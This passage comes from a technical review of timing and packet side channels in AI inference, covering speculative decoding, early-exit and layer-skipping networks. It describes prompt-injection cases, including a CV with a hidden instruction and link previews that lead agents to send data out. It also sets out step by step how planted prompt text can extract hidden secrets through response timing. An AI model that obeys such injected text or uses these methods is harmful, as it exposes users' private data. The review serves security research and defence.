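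By this standard, the attack succeeded 23% to 36% of the time. Naming a disease from the public list at random would succeed 6% of the time, which is a fairer baseline than the 2% for exact matches. Even the 6% baseline makes the attack look slightly better than it is, because three or four of the listed diseases each share symptoms with five or six of the 50 test diseases. An attacker who always named one of those three or four would score 10% to 12% without looking at any traffic.

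The lists also overlap. Both contain the same question about the symptoms of the common cold, word for word, and both include stroke, depression and heart failure. With only 50 test questions, a score of 24% has a standard error of about six percentage points if the five traces of each question tend to succeed or fail together. REST's 35% is well above 12%, but the scores for LADE and BiLD are only about two standard errors above that. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an eavesdropper who doesn't know the questions can still learn something about their subject, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

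### New conversations on a larger model

In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on whether speculation patterns reveal meaning, because they gave the attacker many different conversations on each topic. They served the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through vLLM with speculative decoding and collected about 5,000 traces. Some requests described a patient and asked which of several diseases fitted best, while others concerned contract clauses. Each set had ten topics, such as a particular disease or type of clause, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The classifier was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order, and they held back a tenth of the traces for testing.

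With only the number of tokens in each group, the classifier identified the correct topic for 76.5% of the medical conversations and 60.9% of the legal ones when drafts were three tokens long, and for 77.7% and 64.9% when they were six. Adding token lengths raised accuracy to between 86% and 92%.

The classifier had not seen these conversations before, so it could not have succeeded by recognizing a recorded answer. But the medical requests, which were made from structured patient records, evidently shared much of their text. When Zhang and colleagues used a victim's trace to retrieve the closest examples from the training data, the retrieved prompts had an average semantic similarity of 0.943 to the victim's. The figure for legal prompts was only 0.470, which makes the 61% to 65% on legal topics the more convincing result. Still, contract clauses of one type tend to use standard language,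 so answers about them may share phrases as well as a subject.

The traces may also have been cleaner than a real eavesdropper's, because Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the token data from the service's unencrypted output while capturing the packets.

A speculation pattern can also reflect a response's layout. Zhang and colleagues found that three-token packets from DeepSeek's commercial service had very similar contents and marked the start of a new line or section. An eavesdropper could use such packets to tell a numbered list from a paragraph. The layout helps identify a topic only if answers on that topic usually share it.

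The evidence suggests that a speculation pattern mainly identifies particular text, but that texts on the same subject share enough phrases and formatting for an attacker with hundreds of examples to recognize the subject of a new conversation. None of the experiments tests whether the pattern would reveal the subject if two answers had only their meaning in common.

### Questions that are not on the list

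In all of these experiments the attacker chooses from a closed list. When Wei and colleagues lengthened the list from five questions to 50, the attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 68% against LADE, stayed at or just below 100% against REST, and fluctuated between 40% and 60% against BiLD. The attack also works outside medicine. On 50 questions about insurance, accuracy across the temperatures tested was 97% to 100% for REST, 38% to 92% for BiLD and 17% to 59% for LADE. People ask a general-purpose assistant far more than 50 different questions, and there is no good basis for extending these trends to thousands.

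A bigger problem is that the classifier has no option for "none of these". It would assign one of the 50 diagnoses even to a patient who asks the chatbot about parking. An attacker could reject weak matches, but would then need to know how often unrelated conversations produce strong matches. McDonald and Bar Or consider unrelated conversations, but their attack uses packet sizes and timing in general, not speculation patterns alone.

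Most later work still uses a closed list of prompts. Pouryousef and colleagues sent the same 60 prompts 100 times each to every model they tested, and assumed that the attacker could tell exactly where each interaction began and ended. On a real connection, the attacker would first have to separate the chatbot's answers from other traffic.

The choice of models also limits these findings. Wei and colleagues' largest target had 8 billion parameters and Zhang and colleagues' vLLM target had 32 billion, both far smaller than the leading commercial models. A larger model is not necessarily safer, but results from one pair of models are weak evidence about another. Carlini and Nasr warn against using their results to rank the speedups, because several of the speedups required different underlying models.

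Few studies have examined this leak so far. In October 2026, Jones and colleagues cited only work by Carlini and Nasr and by Wei and colleagues when they reviewed side channels from speculative decoding. *Wiretapping LLMs* (Soleimani, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes another attack, which inferred private attributes of users of medical and financial applications on a vLLM service with 71% to 92% accuracy. The attack uses both token sizes and whether a server-side speedup produced the tokens, so its accuracy does not measure speculation patterns alone.

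### From patterns to text

Zhang and colleagues reconstruct whole conversations, but every reconstruction uses token lengths as well as token counts. Their system first retrieves known conversations whose traces resemble the victim's. A language model on the attacker's computer then writes a similar answer, whose tokens must match the lengths in the victim's trace. A second model proposes prompts that could have led to that answer. The attacker sends these prompts to the service, compares the new traces with the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

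The attack reportedly succeeded for 95% of victims on average, where success means at least 50% similarity to the original prompt. That threshold is low for the medical data, since the retrieved prompts were already very similar to the victims' before any reconstruction. On the legal data, the semantic similarity of the recovered prompts rose from 0.470 to between 0.54 and 0.58, which suggests that the attack recovered the general subject but not the user's actual words.

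The recovered legal answers were much closer to the originals, seemingly because the attacker could see token lengths. On the vLLM service, the character-level similarity of the answers rose from 0.416 to 0.940 when the attacker could see the length of each token. It reached only 0.719 when the attacker could see just the total length of each group. The two tests also used different draft lengths, so they are not perfectly comparable.

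Token counts would be a poor basis for reconstructing an answer, as a rough calculation shows. With drafts of four tokens and an acceptance rate of 0.7, a 200-token answer needs about 72 cycles. Each cycle yields between one and five tokens, so there are at most 5⁷², or about 2¹⁶⁷, patterns of that length. If the model had just two plausible choices for each token, there would be 2²⁰⁰ possible answers. Even if all of them took 72 cycles, the average pattern would fit about eight billion texts. Choosing among 50 known questions, by contrast, takes fewer than six bits (log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6), which a few cycles could supply if the patterns were perfectly repeatable.

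An attacker can narrow the possibilities by guessing prompts instead of answers, because a prompt largely determines what the model writes at low temperature. The attacker can send each guess to the real service and compare its trace with the victim's. This is fingerprinting again, but with a list of candidates that grows during the attack, and it can succeed only if one of the guesses is close to what the user asked.

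## Can an attacker who influences the prompt extract secrets through speed?

An attacker who can add text to the prompt can choose questions whose answers arrive faster or slower depending on a secret elsewhere in the prompt, while an eavesdropper has to wait for whatever the user asks. In the laboratory, this was enough to pick a hidden prompt out of 1,000 and to read the first digit of a hidden number. Longer secrets, such as telephone numbers, remain untested.

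### Questions with unseen answers

Suppose a prompt says, "The secret number is 527. Do not reveal it," followed by text the attacker chose. If the attacker could read the reply, they could probably tell the model to ignore its instructions and print the number, as Carlini and Nasr point out. An attacker who can only time the reply needs to ask a question whose answer changes the timing.

Blind SQL injection solves the same problem for databases. SQL is the language that websites use to query databases. In an injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into a web form and the database runs it. In the blind version, the page doesn't display the result. *Blind SQL Injection*, a guide from the software security foundation OWASP, describes a timed form of the attack in which the injected fragment makes the database wait ten seconds if the first letter of a name is A. If there is no delay,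 the attacker tries B, and so on, and can eventually spell out a whole password.

Some systems block the commands that make a database wait. *Time-Based Blind SQL Injection with Heavy Queries* describes a way around this, which is to combine a condition about the secret with a deliberately slow query. If the condition is false, the database skips the slow part. In one example, the page took 14 seconds to load when the condition was true and one second when it was false. Ten such measurements showed that the first letter of a username was "w". Attacks on speculative decoding resemble this method because the delay is a by-product of work that the system either does or skips. They are harder to carry out because the delays are much shorter and a language model may misinterpret the question.

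### Who could be in this position?

The malicious company in Carlini and Nasr's scenario writes the prompt template but can't see the conversation. That could happen if the user's device contacts the model provider directly and the application is built to keep the conversation private.

Documents are a more common way for outsiders to get text into a prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, which a recruiter's AI system then obeys. David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection is misleading for defense. Databases can reliably keep data from running as instructions, but a language model just predicts the next token from everything in the prompt. Even a reliable barrier between data and instructions wouldn't stop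 a malicious template, because the attacker's text there is the application's own instructions.

The applicant would find it hard to use timing, however, because they would have to observe the recruiter's network traffic as well as write the CV, and one document may get only one reply. An attacker would have a better chance if they could observe the network traffic of an assistant that automatically summarizes emails and send it many emails, provided the assistant reads each one alongside the same private information.

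Even then, there may be an easier way to steal the information. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes instructions hidden in a web page's title or description, which some systems read automatically to preview a link. An AI agent that follows them can send private data to the attacker over the network while its visible reply looks harmless, so the attacker doesn't need to infer the data from delays. Timing is therefore most useful against an assistant that cannot open links or send messages.

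### Combining a hundred weak clues

Carlini and Nasr call their first active attack boosting. The victim's hidden prompt is one of 1,000 questions from a public dataset, and the attacker knows the list. The attacker also has 100 possible additions to the prompt, such as "speak like a pirate when answering" and "summarize the answer briefly".

Before the attack, the attacker sends every question with every addition, a total of 100,000 requests, and records the delays in the first 100 tokens of each reply. The attacker then trains a separate classifier for each addition. During the attack, the victim's device sends the hidden question once with each addition, and the attacker combines the classifiers' predictions.

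With 100 additions, the attack identified the hidden question perfectly for all five speedups tested. Twenty additions were enough only when Carlini and Nasr ignored network delay. Choosing among 1,000 possible questions takes about ten bits of information, so the attacker needs an average of only a tenth of a bit from each of 100 replies, or half a bit from each of 20.

An attacker probably learns more by varying the text added to the prompt than by repeating the same prompt. Repetition averages out measurement noise, but it doesn't separate two questions whose answers happen to have similar speculation patterns. Adding an instruction such as "talk like a pirate" may change those answers enough to tell the questions apart.

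The attack still depends on a list of candidates, and the profiling work grows in proportion to the length of that list. The attack would therefore be infeasible for a ten-digit telephone number, which has up to ten billion possible values.

### A question that only the large model can answer

The capability-gap attack doesn't need the list because it asks about one part of the secret at a time. Carlini and Nasr tested it only on speculative decoding with a separate small drafter. The attacker asks a yes-or-no question that the target model can answer and the drafter can't, such as a confusingly worded one about whether the hidden number starts with a 5.

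The first token of the reply takes about the same time whatever happens, since it always needs one full cycle. The second token is the informative one. If the target accepts the drafter's first token, the same cycle always yields at least one more, so the second token is ready immediately. If the target rejects it, the second token has to wait for another cycle. With the best question Carlini and Nasr found, the drafter always answered "no":

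| Is the first digit a 5? | Drafter proposes | Target's answer | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | After another cycle |
| No | No | No | Immediately |

A slow second token therefore means the guess was right. If a cycle takes 36 milliseconds, the attacker has to detect a pause of roughly that length. On a server that sends each cycle's tokens in one packet, the size of the first packet should also reveal whether the guess was right.

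The attack fails if both models answer correctly, because the target then accepts the first token whether the answer is yes or no. This happened too often with the obvious question, "Is the first digit in the number X?" Timing the responses distinguished right guesses from wrong ones with only 56.2% accuracy, barely better than chance.

Carlini and Nasr had GPT-4o reword the question, kept the wordings that worked best, and repeated this for ten rounds. The best wording was "When looking at that number, is X the initial digit? Yes or no?", with a success rate of 97.2%. The search produced 910 candidates, which took under an hour to test on one processor. The calls to GPT-4o cost about $0.20.

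The 97.2% result is for a target with 7 billion parameters and a drafter with 1.5 or 2 billion (the paper gives both figures). With a 70-billion-parameter target and a 7-billion-parameter drafter, the best question reached 99.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model was large enough to answer the first pair's question but not the second's. The attack depends on the difference between the two models, so a better drafter does not prevent it if the target is better still.

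Both percentages probably overstate how well the attack would work in practice. Carlini and Nasr scored each wording by querying the target and the drafter on 1,000 random numbers, which seems to leave out the noise of a real network. An attacker who times a single pause would make more mistakes, although repeating the query would reduce them.

### From one digit to a card number

Carlini and Nasr claim in their abstract that an active attacker can recover phone and credit card numbers. In their experiment, however, the secret was a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the reported success rates are for its first digit. Boosting can handle 1,000 candidates without relying on the capability gap.

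Carlini and Nasr propose using the capability gap to ask about each digit of a secret in turn. This should make larger secrets feasible to extract, because the number of questions grows with the number of digits rather than the number of possible values. They acknowledge that this sometimes gets a digit wrong, and suggest using boosting once only a few thousand candidates remain.

The chance of at least one error grows with the length of the number. A rough calculation can assume that the success rate is the same for every digit and for right and wrong guesses, and that errors are independent. A three-digit number takes up to 29 questions, nine for the first digit and ten for each of the others, while a 16-digit card number takes up to 160.

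| Success rate per question | All 29 correct | All 160 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 97.2% | 44% | 1% |
| 99.3% | 82% | 33% |

An attacker could improve these odds by asking about each digit in several wordings. But language models often process several digits as one token, so a question about the eleventh digit may be too hard for the target model as well. The claim about card numbers is a plausible extrapolation, but the experiment does not test it.

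Newer systems may also be harder to attack this way. Drafters in the EAGLE family read the target's internal state, which may already contain the answer, so they might fail less often on questions that the target gets right. A reasoning model writes hidden text before its visible reply, so the "yes" or "no" would not be the first token it generates. A model that refuses to discuss the secret at all would presumably reveal no information to the attacker.

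An attacker who can give the model instructions might not need speculative decoding. The prompt could ask for a long essay if the secret's first digit is 5 and a single word otherwise, which would be the closest equivalent of making a database wait ten seconds. The capability-gap question has the advantage that both answers are short and look innocent.

### Why the failure of gradient search matters

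Carlini and Nasr also used a less crude method than rewording a question by trial and error. They gave the attacker full access to both the target and the drafter and used greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which looks for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that pushes a model toward a chosen behavior. GCG needs an objective that changes smoothly, and response time doesn't, so they replaced time with the gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to a token such as "yes".

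When the hidden prompt came from a small known set, the search found a working string in less than 30 minutes. The search failed when the secret could take many values. Carlini and Nasr found this failure surprising because their reworded questions prove that suitable strings exist.

For now, without a general search method, an attacker needs a secret that breaks down into simple questions, as a number breaks down into digits. It isn't obvious how to do this efficiently for a paragraph about somebody's health. But the search's failure isn't evidence that systems are safe, because it missed solutions that GPT-4o found for $0.20. A better search method could make the attack work on other kinds of secret without any change to the targeted systems.

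### Extracting the drafter's text collection

Some drafters themselves contain secrets. The text collection that REST copies from may include a company's documents or conversations with other users. Wei and colleagues showed that an ordinary user can discover its contents. This attacker reads the answers and sees which tokens arrive together. The attacker in Carlini and Nasr's scenario does not read the answers.

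When several tokens arrive in one cycle, REST must have copied all but the last from the collection, since the last comes from the target. The user can write down those tokens and ask for more text. Wei and colleagues tried three ways of asking, using the same 120,000 conversations as in their fingerprinting tests, and averaged the results over three runs:

| What the user asks for | Sequences after 20 minutes | Sequences after 3 hours |
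|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Paragraphs containing common English words | 31,000 | 190,000 |
| Continuations of sequences already found | 35,000 | 200,000 |

Random paragraphs soon began to repeat sequences the user had already found. Continuing a known sequence worked best because such a sequence is often part of a longer passage in the collection.

The totals are less alarming than they sound because the target keeps only tokens that it would have written anyway. The user learns that a phrase is in the collection, not what an unknown document says. That matters for a rare phrase, such as a person's name followed by a diagnosis, but not for a stock phrase like "on the other hand", and the user has to get the model to write the rare phrase first. Wei and colleagues count unique sequences and do not report how many were sensitive or what share of the collection they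 cover.

With REST, a user could also test a specific guess by asking the model to repeat a sentence and watching whether the output arrives in bursts. This is an inference from REST's design, and Wei and colleagues did not measure it.

The same reasoning applies to suffix decoding. In *SuffixDecoding*, Oliaro, Jia and colleagues (2024) estimate that a typical server can store about a month of earlier answers. The drafter looks up the most recent tokens in this store and ranks continuations by how often each followed them before. If a phrase occurs only once, its single recorded continuation gets an estimated probability of 1, so the drafter can propose text that appeared in only one user's conversation. Suffix decoding also copies from the current prompt, so asking the model to repeat a guessed sentence would not show whether the sentence was in the store. An attacker would have to get the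 model to write the sentence without including it in the request.

Padding wouldn't help against this attacker, who decrypts the packets and can count the tokens in each. Wei and colleagues recommend filling such collections only with public data and removing personal details.

A user can discover a drafter's settings in a similar way. Wei and colleagues asked a model with lookahead decoding to repeat the letter A 60 times. This output is so predictable that nearly every draft succeeds, so the largest number of tokens per cycle revealed the length of the stored sequences. Such settings may be commercially valuable, but they contain no information about other users.

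### Making drafts fail on purpose

Added text can also slow a model down. *Speedbumps*, by Jones and colleagues, uses a gradient search modeled on GCG to find 20-token suffixes that make the target model reject more of the drafter's proposals. An attacker could hide one of these suffixes in a news article or web page that an AI application processes. Slowing the model is easier than extracting a secret, because the suffix can slow every reply and doesn't have to depend on what the prompt contains.

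Under greedy decoding, the stronger attack on each task reduced the speedup by an average of 12.2% for programming and 36.8% for news summaries, with mathematics in between. The worst case was EAGLE-3 on summaries, where the number of tokens produced per cycle fell from 5.68 to 1.77, so the target model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token. When the model sampled its tokens, some attacks made speculative decoding slower than decoding without speculation.

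The suffixes work mostly by changing the target model's output. On summaries, a standard measure of quality fell by almost half. In tests on mathematics, Jones and colleagues added a penalty for changing the target's behavior. This restored most of the lost accuracy but generally removed 66% to 95% of the slowdown, measured in tokens per cycle. The attacker also needs full access to the target model, and suffixes designed for one target kept only 12% to 43% of their effect on another.

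Other researchers have tried to slow the model without visibly changing its answers. In *Mistletoe*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026) search for a separate suffix for each prompt and discard candidates that shift the target's probabilities too far. When Jones and colleagues used that attack's objective in their own search, the average yield fell only from 3.70 to 3.56 tokens per cycle. *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (2026) also aims for normal-looking answers, because quality monitors would flag gibberish. It likewise assumes full access to the target and the drafter.

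These attacks raise the operator's costs but steal no data. None of the experiments tests whether they could also strengthen a leak, and a successful slowdown might weaken it. If every draft failed, every answer would arrive one token at a time and the speculation pattern would disappear. To reveal a secret, a suffix would have to make drafts fail only when the secret has a particular property. Carlini and Nasr tried to find such a suffix with gradient search and failed.

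A timing leak could more plausibly help the slowdown attack. Jones and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use the timing of a live service to work out how many tokens it accepts per cycle, and use that to tune a suffix without a copy of the model.

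## What do early exits and skipped layers reveal about an input?

When an image classifier stops early on easy pictures, an eavesdropper can learn something about each picture from how long the classifier takes to answer. In laboratory tests, the response time was often enough to tell that a mole was probably benign, but it revealed little about which of 10 or 20 kinds of object a picture showed. Nearly all the measurements come from image classifiers and small sensors, and nobody appears to have measured the same leak in a language model running as a service.

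### How a network decides to do less

An ordinary classifier passes its input through every layer and answers at the end. An early-exit network has extra output layers partway through, called exits, each of which assigns a probability to every possible answer. The network stops at the first exit that is confident enough. Two common tests for confidence are

largest pᵢ ≥ threshold, or −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ≤ threshold,

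where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. The sum in the second test is the entropy, which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability. Suppose, for example, that a network stops when the entropy is below 0.2. An exit that is 98% sure a mole is benign has an entropy of about 0.1, so the network stops there. At 70% the entropy is about 0.61, and the image continues to the next layers.

A cascade applies the same rule to a series of models or sub-networks, ordered from least to most computation. One cascade, RANet, processes a low-resolution version of the picture first and moves to finer versions only if needed. A picture of a large, plain object therefore tends to exit early, after less computation than a picture of a small one.

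Networks can skip layers without using a confidence threshold. SkipNet has small gates that use the output of the previous layers to determine whether the next block of layers runs. BlockDrop uses a separate policy network to select all the blocks to run, based on the input image, before the main network runs.

### When an exit gives something away

A network with three exits sorts its inputs into three groups. If later exits take measurably longer, an observer can infer an input's group from how long it takes. The group gives information about the input's private category only if the groups contain different mixtures of those categories.

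*Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks* (Kannan, Feamster and Hoffmann, 2023) describes a speech recognizer that exited early on 61.6% of the inputs it classified as "on" but only 33.4% of those it classified as "off". If the two words are equally common, an observer who guesses "on" after every early exit and "off" otherwise is right 64% of the time. The exit rates differed because the recognizer applied the same confidence threshold to both words, although its average confidence was 0.83 for "on" and 0.76 for "off".

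The number of groups also limits the leak. An observer who knows only an input's group can do no better than guess one category for each group, so with n equally common categories and k groups, the guess is right at most k/n of the time. With three exits, an observer could in principle distinguish benign from malignant moles perfectly, but could identify an object's category at most 30% of the time if there were ten equally common categories, and at most 15% if there were twenty.

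### Measurements on six image classifiers

Akinsanya and Brennan tested six adaptive neural networks. Two had early exits (Branchy-AlexNet and Shallow-Deep Networks, or SDN), two were cascades (RANet and MSDNet), and two skipped layers (SkipNet and BlockDrop). The models ran on a laptop, and a second computer on the same local network sent the images and timed the replies. A network round trip typically took 1.35 milliseconds.

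The images came from four datasets:

- photographs of skin moles, half benign and half malignant
- faces in three age groups
- CIFAR-10, small pictures of ten kinds of object
- CIFAR-100, small pictures of 100 kinds, which the attacker had only to place in one of 20 broader groups

After profiling images of known categories, the attacker trained a small neural network to guess an image's category from its time alone. Akinsanya and Brennan also drew a smooth curve through the recorded times and split the times into clusters at the curve's low points. For Branchy-AlexNet on the mole images, the three clusters matched the three exits.

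The table shows the attack's accuracy over all images and in its most accurate cluster.

| Images | Network | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in best cluster | Share of images in that cluster | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moles | Branchy-AlexNet | 70.4% | 82.6% | 27.3% | 50% |
| Moles | RANet | 72.3% | 95.1% | 23.4% | 50% |
| Moles | MSDNet | 68.1% | 89.3% | 20.8% | 50% |
| Moles | SDN | 63.9% | 66.7% | 2.8% | 50% |
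| Moles | SkipNet | 54.6% | 77.1% | 10.3% | 50% |
| Faces | SDN | 43.2% | 94.3% | 5.4% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BlockDrop | 25.9% | 98.9% | 4.8% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Branchy-AlexNet | 16.1% | 22.2% | 28.8% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | RANet | 12.1% | 25.0% | 2.2% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | MSDNet | 7.3% | 9.3% | 20.0% | 5% |

The mole results are the most worrying because the accurate clusters are large. RANet's most accurate cluster, which is also its fastest, holds almost a quarter of the images, and nearly all of them show benign moles. Half of all the images show benign moles, so this cluster must contain about 44% of the benign moles and only 2% of the malignant ones.

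So a fast reply gives an eavesdropper good evidence that a mole is benign, but a slow one is weak evidence of cancer. About 64% of the moles that get a slower reply from RANet are malignant, compared with 50% before any measurement. If the same rates held in a clinic where one mole in ten is malignant, the chance of malignancy would be about 16% after a slow reply and 0.6% after a fast one.

BlockDrop's result on CIFAR-10 is more extreme. When a picture's inference time fell in the small cluster, which held 5% of the pictures, the attacker identified its category with 98.9% accuracy. For the rest, accuracy was only 21.6%. If nearly all the pictures in the small cluster belong to the same category, the cluster contains almost half of that category. The danger therefore depends heavily on which category a user's picture belongs to. Akinsanya and Brennan could not get BlockDrop's training code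 to work for moles or faces, so nobody knows whether it would isolate a medical category as sharply.

With 20 categories, the overall leak almost disappears. The six networks scored between 5.1% and 7.3%, against 5% for guessing. The k/n limit explains some of this weakness, but even a network with three exits could have reached 15%, so the exits evidently did not correspond closely to the categories.

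The best-cluster figures need some caution, because picking the best of several clusters after the fact favors small clusters that score well by chance. On CIFAR-100, BlockDrop had a cluster with 100% accuracy that held only four of the 10,000 images. The timings were also less noisy than an attacker would normally get. Akinsanya and Brennan averaged five timings of each image, whereas a patient would probably submit a photograph once. Their server also handled one request at a time, so no other user's image could delay a reply. When they repeated some of the tests over the public internet, they still found sizable leaks, though most were weaker.

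The controls were AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-110, three ordinary networks that run the same layers for every image. The attack on them scored 47% to 50% on moles and 32% to 35% on faces, about the same as guessing. This is good evidence that the leak in the other networks came from their adaptive shortcuts.

Besides revealing an image's category, timing can help an attacker detect adversarial images, which are altered very slightly to make the classifier misread them. Akinsanya and Brennan created such images, expecting them to need more blocks. From BlockDrop's response time, the attacker could tell them from normal images with 62.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

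### Why benign moles leave early

All four networks with early exits or cascades classified benign moles faster than malignant ones. The training and test sets contained equal numbers of benign and malignant images, so a surplus of benign examples doesn't explain the difference. Akinsanya and Brennan hypothesize that the features early exits learn to recognize are more characteristic of benign moles, but they did not examine those features.

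Faces of people under 20 and over 50 were also easier for all four networks to classify by age than faces of people in between. One likely reason is that the middle group borders both of the others, so a face near either boundary is hard to classify with confidence.

This agreement could help an attacker. If the same categories are easy for many networks, the attacker might be able to guess what a fast reply means before profiling the particular service. This is less likely to work for layer-skipping networks, because the CIFAR-10 categories that were easy for SkipNet differed from those that were easy for BlockDrop.

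### Sensors that stay silent

In the system that Kannan and colleagues attacked, an observer can infer exit decisions from when a sensor sends messages. The sensor is battery-powered, such as one in a wearable device, and runs the first layers of a network and its first exit. If the prediction at that exit is confident enough, the sensor keeps it and sends nothing. Otherwise it sends its intermediate results to a server, which runs the remaining layers. Encryption doesn't hide that the sensor sent a message. If the sensor takes a reading every second and two messages are four seconds apart, the three readings in between exited early.

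One such decision reveals little, but sensor readings tend to repeat, since someone who is walking now will probably still be walking a second later. The attacker therefore used ten consecutive decisions to guess the network's most frequent prediction over that period.

Kannan and colleagues tried this on a real microcontroller that recognized six physical activities. The attacker recovered the exit decisions from the encrypted traffic, even though the experiment dropped 5% of the packets, and identified the main activity in 52% of the blocks. The same attack was right 12% of the time against a version that chose its exits at random. The test covered only 50 blocks, so the 52% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

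In simulations on ten tasks, the attack's average accuracy was 1.85 times as high as against random exits. This ratio uses the exit-rate setting that leaked most for each task, out of 21 tested, so a typical setting would leak less. The test data also had no natural order. For the main tests, Kannan and colleagues built each block from eight inputs of one category and two picked at random, which only approximates how a person's activities change over time.

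An attacker without a copy of the network could still do fairly well by training a substitute on a related task. In one test, a substitute trained to recognize spoken digits helped the attacker infer a network's predictions about handwritten digits. The attack was right 20% of the time, compared with 27% for an attacker who had the real network and about 12% when exits were random. Inputs for some digits, such as zero and seven, exited early about equally often in both networks.

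The sensor could hide its decisions by always sending a message, but it would then lose the energy savings of exiting early. Running the first layers took about 0.05 millijoules, while continuing to the server took more than 30. Kannan and colleagues propose two defenses that use less energy.

Per-class exiting sets a separate threshold for each predicted category, so that all categories exit early about equally often. This reduced the attacker's advantage from 1.85 times to 1.12 times and lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points. But exit rates that are balanced on average still leave patterns within short runs of inputs. Kannan and colleagues prove that for any deterministic exit rule, some order of inputs can reveal the predictions completely. They built such an order for a set of clothing images, and the attacker inferred every prediction. Exit rates also became uneven when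 the data changed. On handwritten digits prepared in a slightly different way, 97% of the 1s exited early but only 55% of the 7s, although the target was 75% for both.

The other defense, confidence-guided randomness, adds a weighted coin toss. Let ρ be the share of inputs that should exit early and α the weight given to the per-class rule. The chance of an early exit is

α + ρ(1 − α) if the rule favors exiting, and ρ(1 − α) if it doesn't.

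If ρ and α are both 0.5, these chances are 75% and 25%. The weight shrinks by 10% each time the network repeats its previous prediction, so the decisions become more random during the long, uniform stretches that help the attacker most. The weight doubles, up to a maximum of 0.5, when the prediction changes.

Within the precision of the experiment, the attack did no better against this defense than against random exits. However, the defense reduced accuracy. Ordinary confidence-based exits were 2.0 to 2.3 percentage points more accurate than random ones, and confidence-guided randomness kept only about a quarter of that gain.

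### Ordinary networks can leak too

A network that runs the same layers on every input can still take slightly longer on some inputs than on others. In *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022) traced one such difference to PyTorch, a widely used software library. Many image networks use max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small window of values. PyTorch's code scanned the window and stored a new maximum whenever it found a larger number, so the sequence 1, 3, 7, 9 required four updates and 9, 7, 3, 1 required only one. Different kinds of pictures produced different numbers of updates and therefore slightly different running times.

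Shukla and colleagues report that a classifier could use these times to identify one of ten image categories with 99.35% accuracy. Each guess used 50,000 measurements, taken inside the program by timing 100 pictures of the same category 500 times each. No eavesdropper would get that many from a single photograph. With five timings per image, accuracy on the ordinary networks in Akinsanya and Brennan's tests was near chance, so the two findings are compatible. Ordinary networks do show timing differences, but these are tiny compared with those from skipping whole layers. When Shukla and colleagues rewrote the pooling code to do the same work for every window, their classifier's accuracy fell to 12%.

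Hardware can also make a fixed network's running time depend on its data. *FeatureBleed* (2026) reports that the matrix unit in recent Intel server processors finishes sooner when more of the numbers it processes are zero. The same effect appeared on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, but more weakly.

### Language models that skip layers

In a language model, early exit can apply to each token separately. An easy token might exit after half the layers, while a hard one might use them all. If the service streamed its output, an eavesdropper could time each token and learn far more than from a single time per image.

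Timing is harder to interpret in language models, partly because each layer stores data about every earlier token, known as keys and values, which later tokens need. A token that exits early has no keys and values in the layers it never reached. According to *vSkipper* (2026), a paper on skipping layers in language model servers, early-exit systems may have to recompute the missing data, keep separate stores for different depths, or copy data from one layer to another. If a system put off the missing work until a later token needed it, the delay would move to that token, and an observer could no longer tell from the timing which token had been hard. vSkipper computes the keys and values even in layers it otherwise skips, so every token still requires a little computation in every layer.

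The leak also depends on what decides which layers to skip. *Think-at-Hard* (2025) describes three approaches:

- Mixture of Depths ranks the tokens at a layer and processes only a fixed number of them.
- FlexiDepth uses a small add-on network to decide whether a token should bypass a layer.
- SkipDecode uses fewer and fewer layers as the answer gets longer, on a fixed schedule.

SkipDecode's schedule depends on a token's position, not its content, so it should add no new leak. FlexiDepth chooses which layers to skip based on content, so its timing could reveal something about the input. Mixture of Depths can do the same total work when processing a prompt, whatever the prompt contains, because all the tokens are available to rank. When generating an answer, it has to choose whether to skip layers for each token before the later tokens exist, so it lacks the full ranking and the work per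 token can vary.

Batching would probably make the timing differences even harder to detect, because the server has to run a layer if any user's token in the batch needs it, even when another user's token skips it. *Think-at-Hard* also notes that layer-skipping methods still have to load all the model's weights, which is the slow part of generating text. The time saved on an easy token may therefore be much smaller than the number of skipped layers suggests.

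Nobody appears to have tested any of this as an attack. Carlini and Nasr assessed Mixture of Depths only from its design. In 2026, Tian and colleagues still described image classification as the most widely studied setting for networks with several exits.

The closest measurement requires an attacker who can run a program on the server, so an eavesdropper on the network could not make it. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) built a small 24-layer Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with an exit after the twelfth layer. The attacker's program ran on the same processor core as the model. That core's matrix unit powers down in stages when idle and can take 20,000 clock cycles to respond after a long time unused, so the attacker could time a calculation of their own to find out how recently the model had used the unit. This revealed with 100% accuracy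 whether the model had exited early.

Kalyanapu and colleagues used the same method on a mixture-of-experts model with two experts, one of which had 24 layers. When the second expert had 16 layers or fewer, they could always tell which expert the model had used. When it had 22 layers, their accuracy was 46%, no better than guessing, so the method would probably fail on experts of equal size. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) cites another hardware attack that used patterns of expert activity to infer prompts and reconstruct responses. That attack also relies on observing the machine that runs the model, not the user's network traffic.

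## Can exit times reveal training data or be made to leak on purpose?

Networks are usually more confident about examples from their training data than about new ones, so training examples tend to leave an early-exit network sooner. An attacker can use this to guess more accurately whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker who can influence the training can also make the network's exit times reveal a property of their choice, such as whether a photograph shows a child.

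### Was this record in the training data?

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a model was trained on a given record. The answer can be sensitive even if the attacker already has the record. For example, if a hospital trained a model on its patients' data, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they were a patient there.

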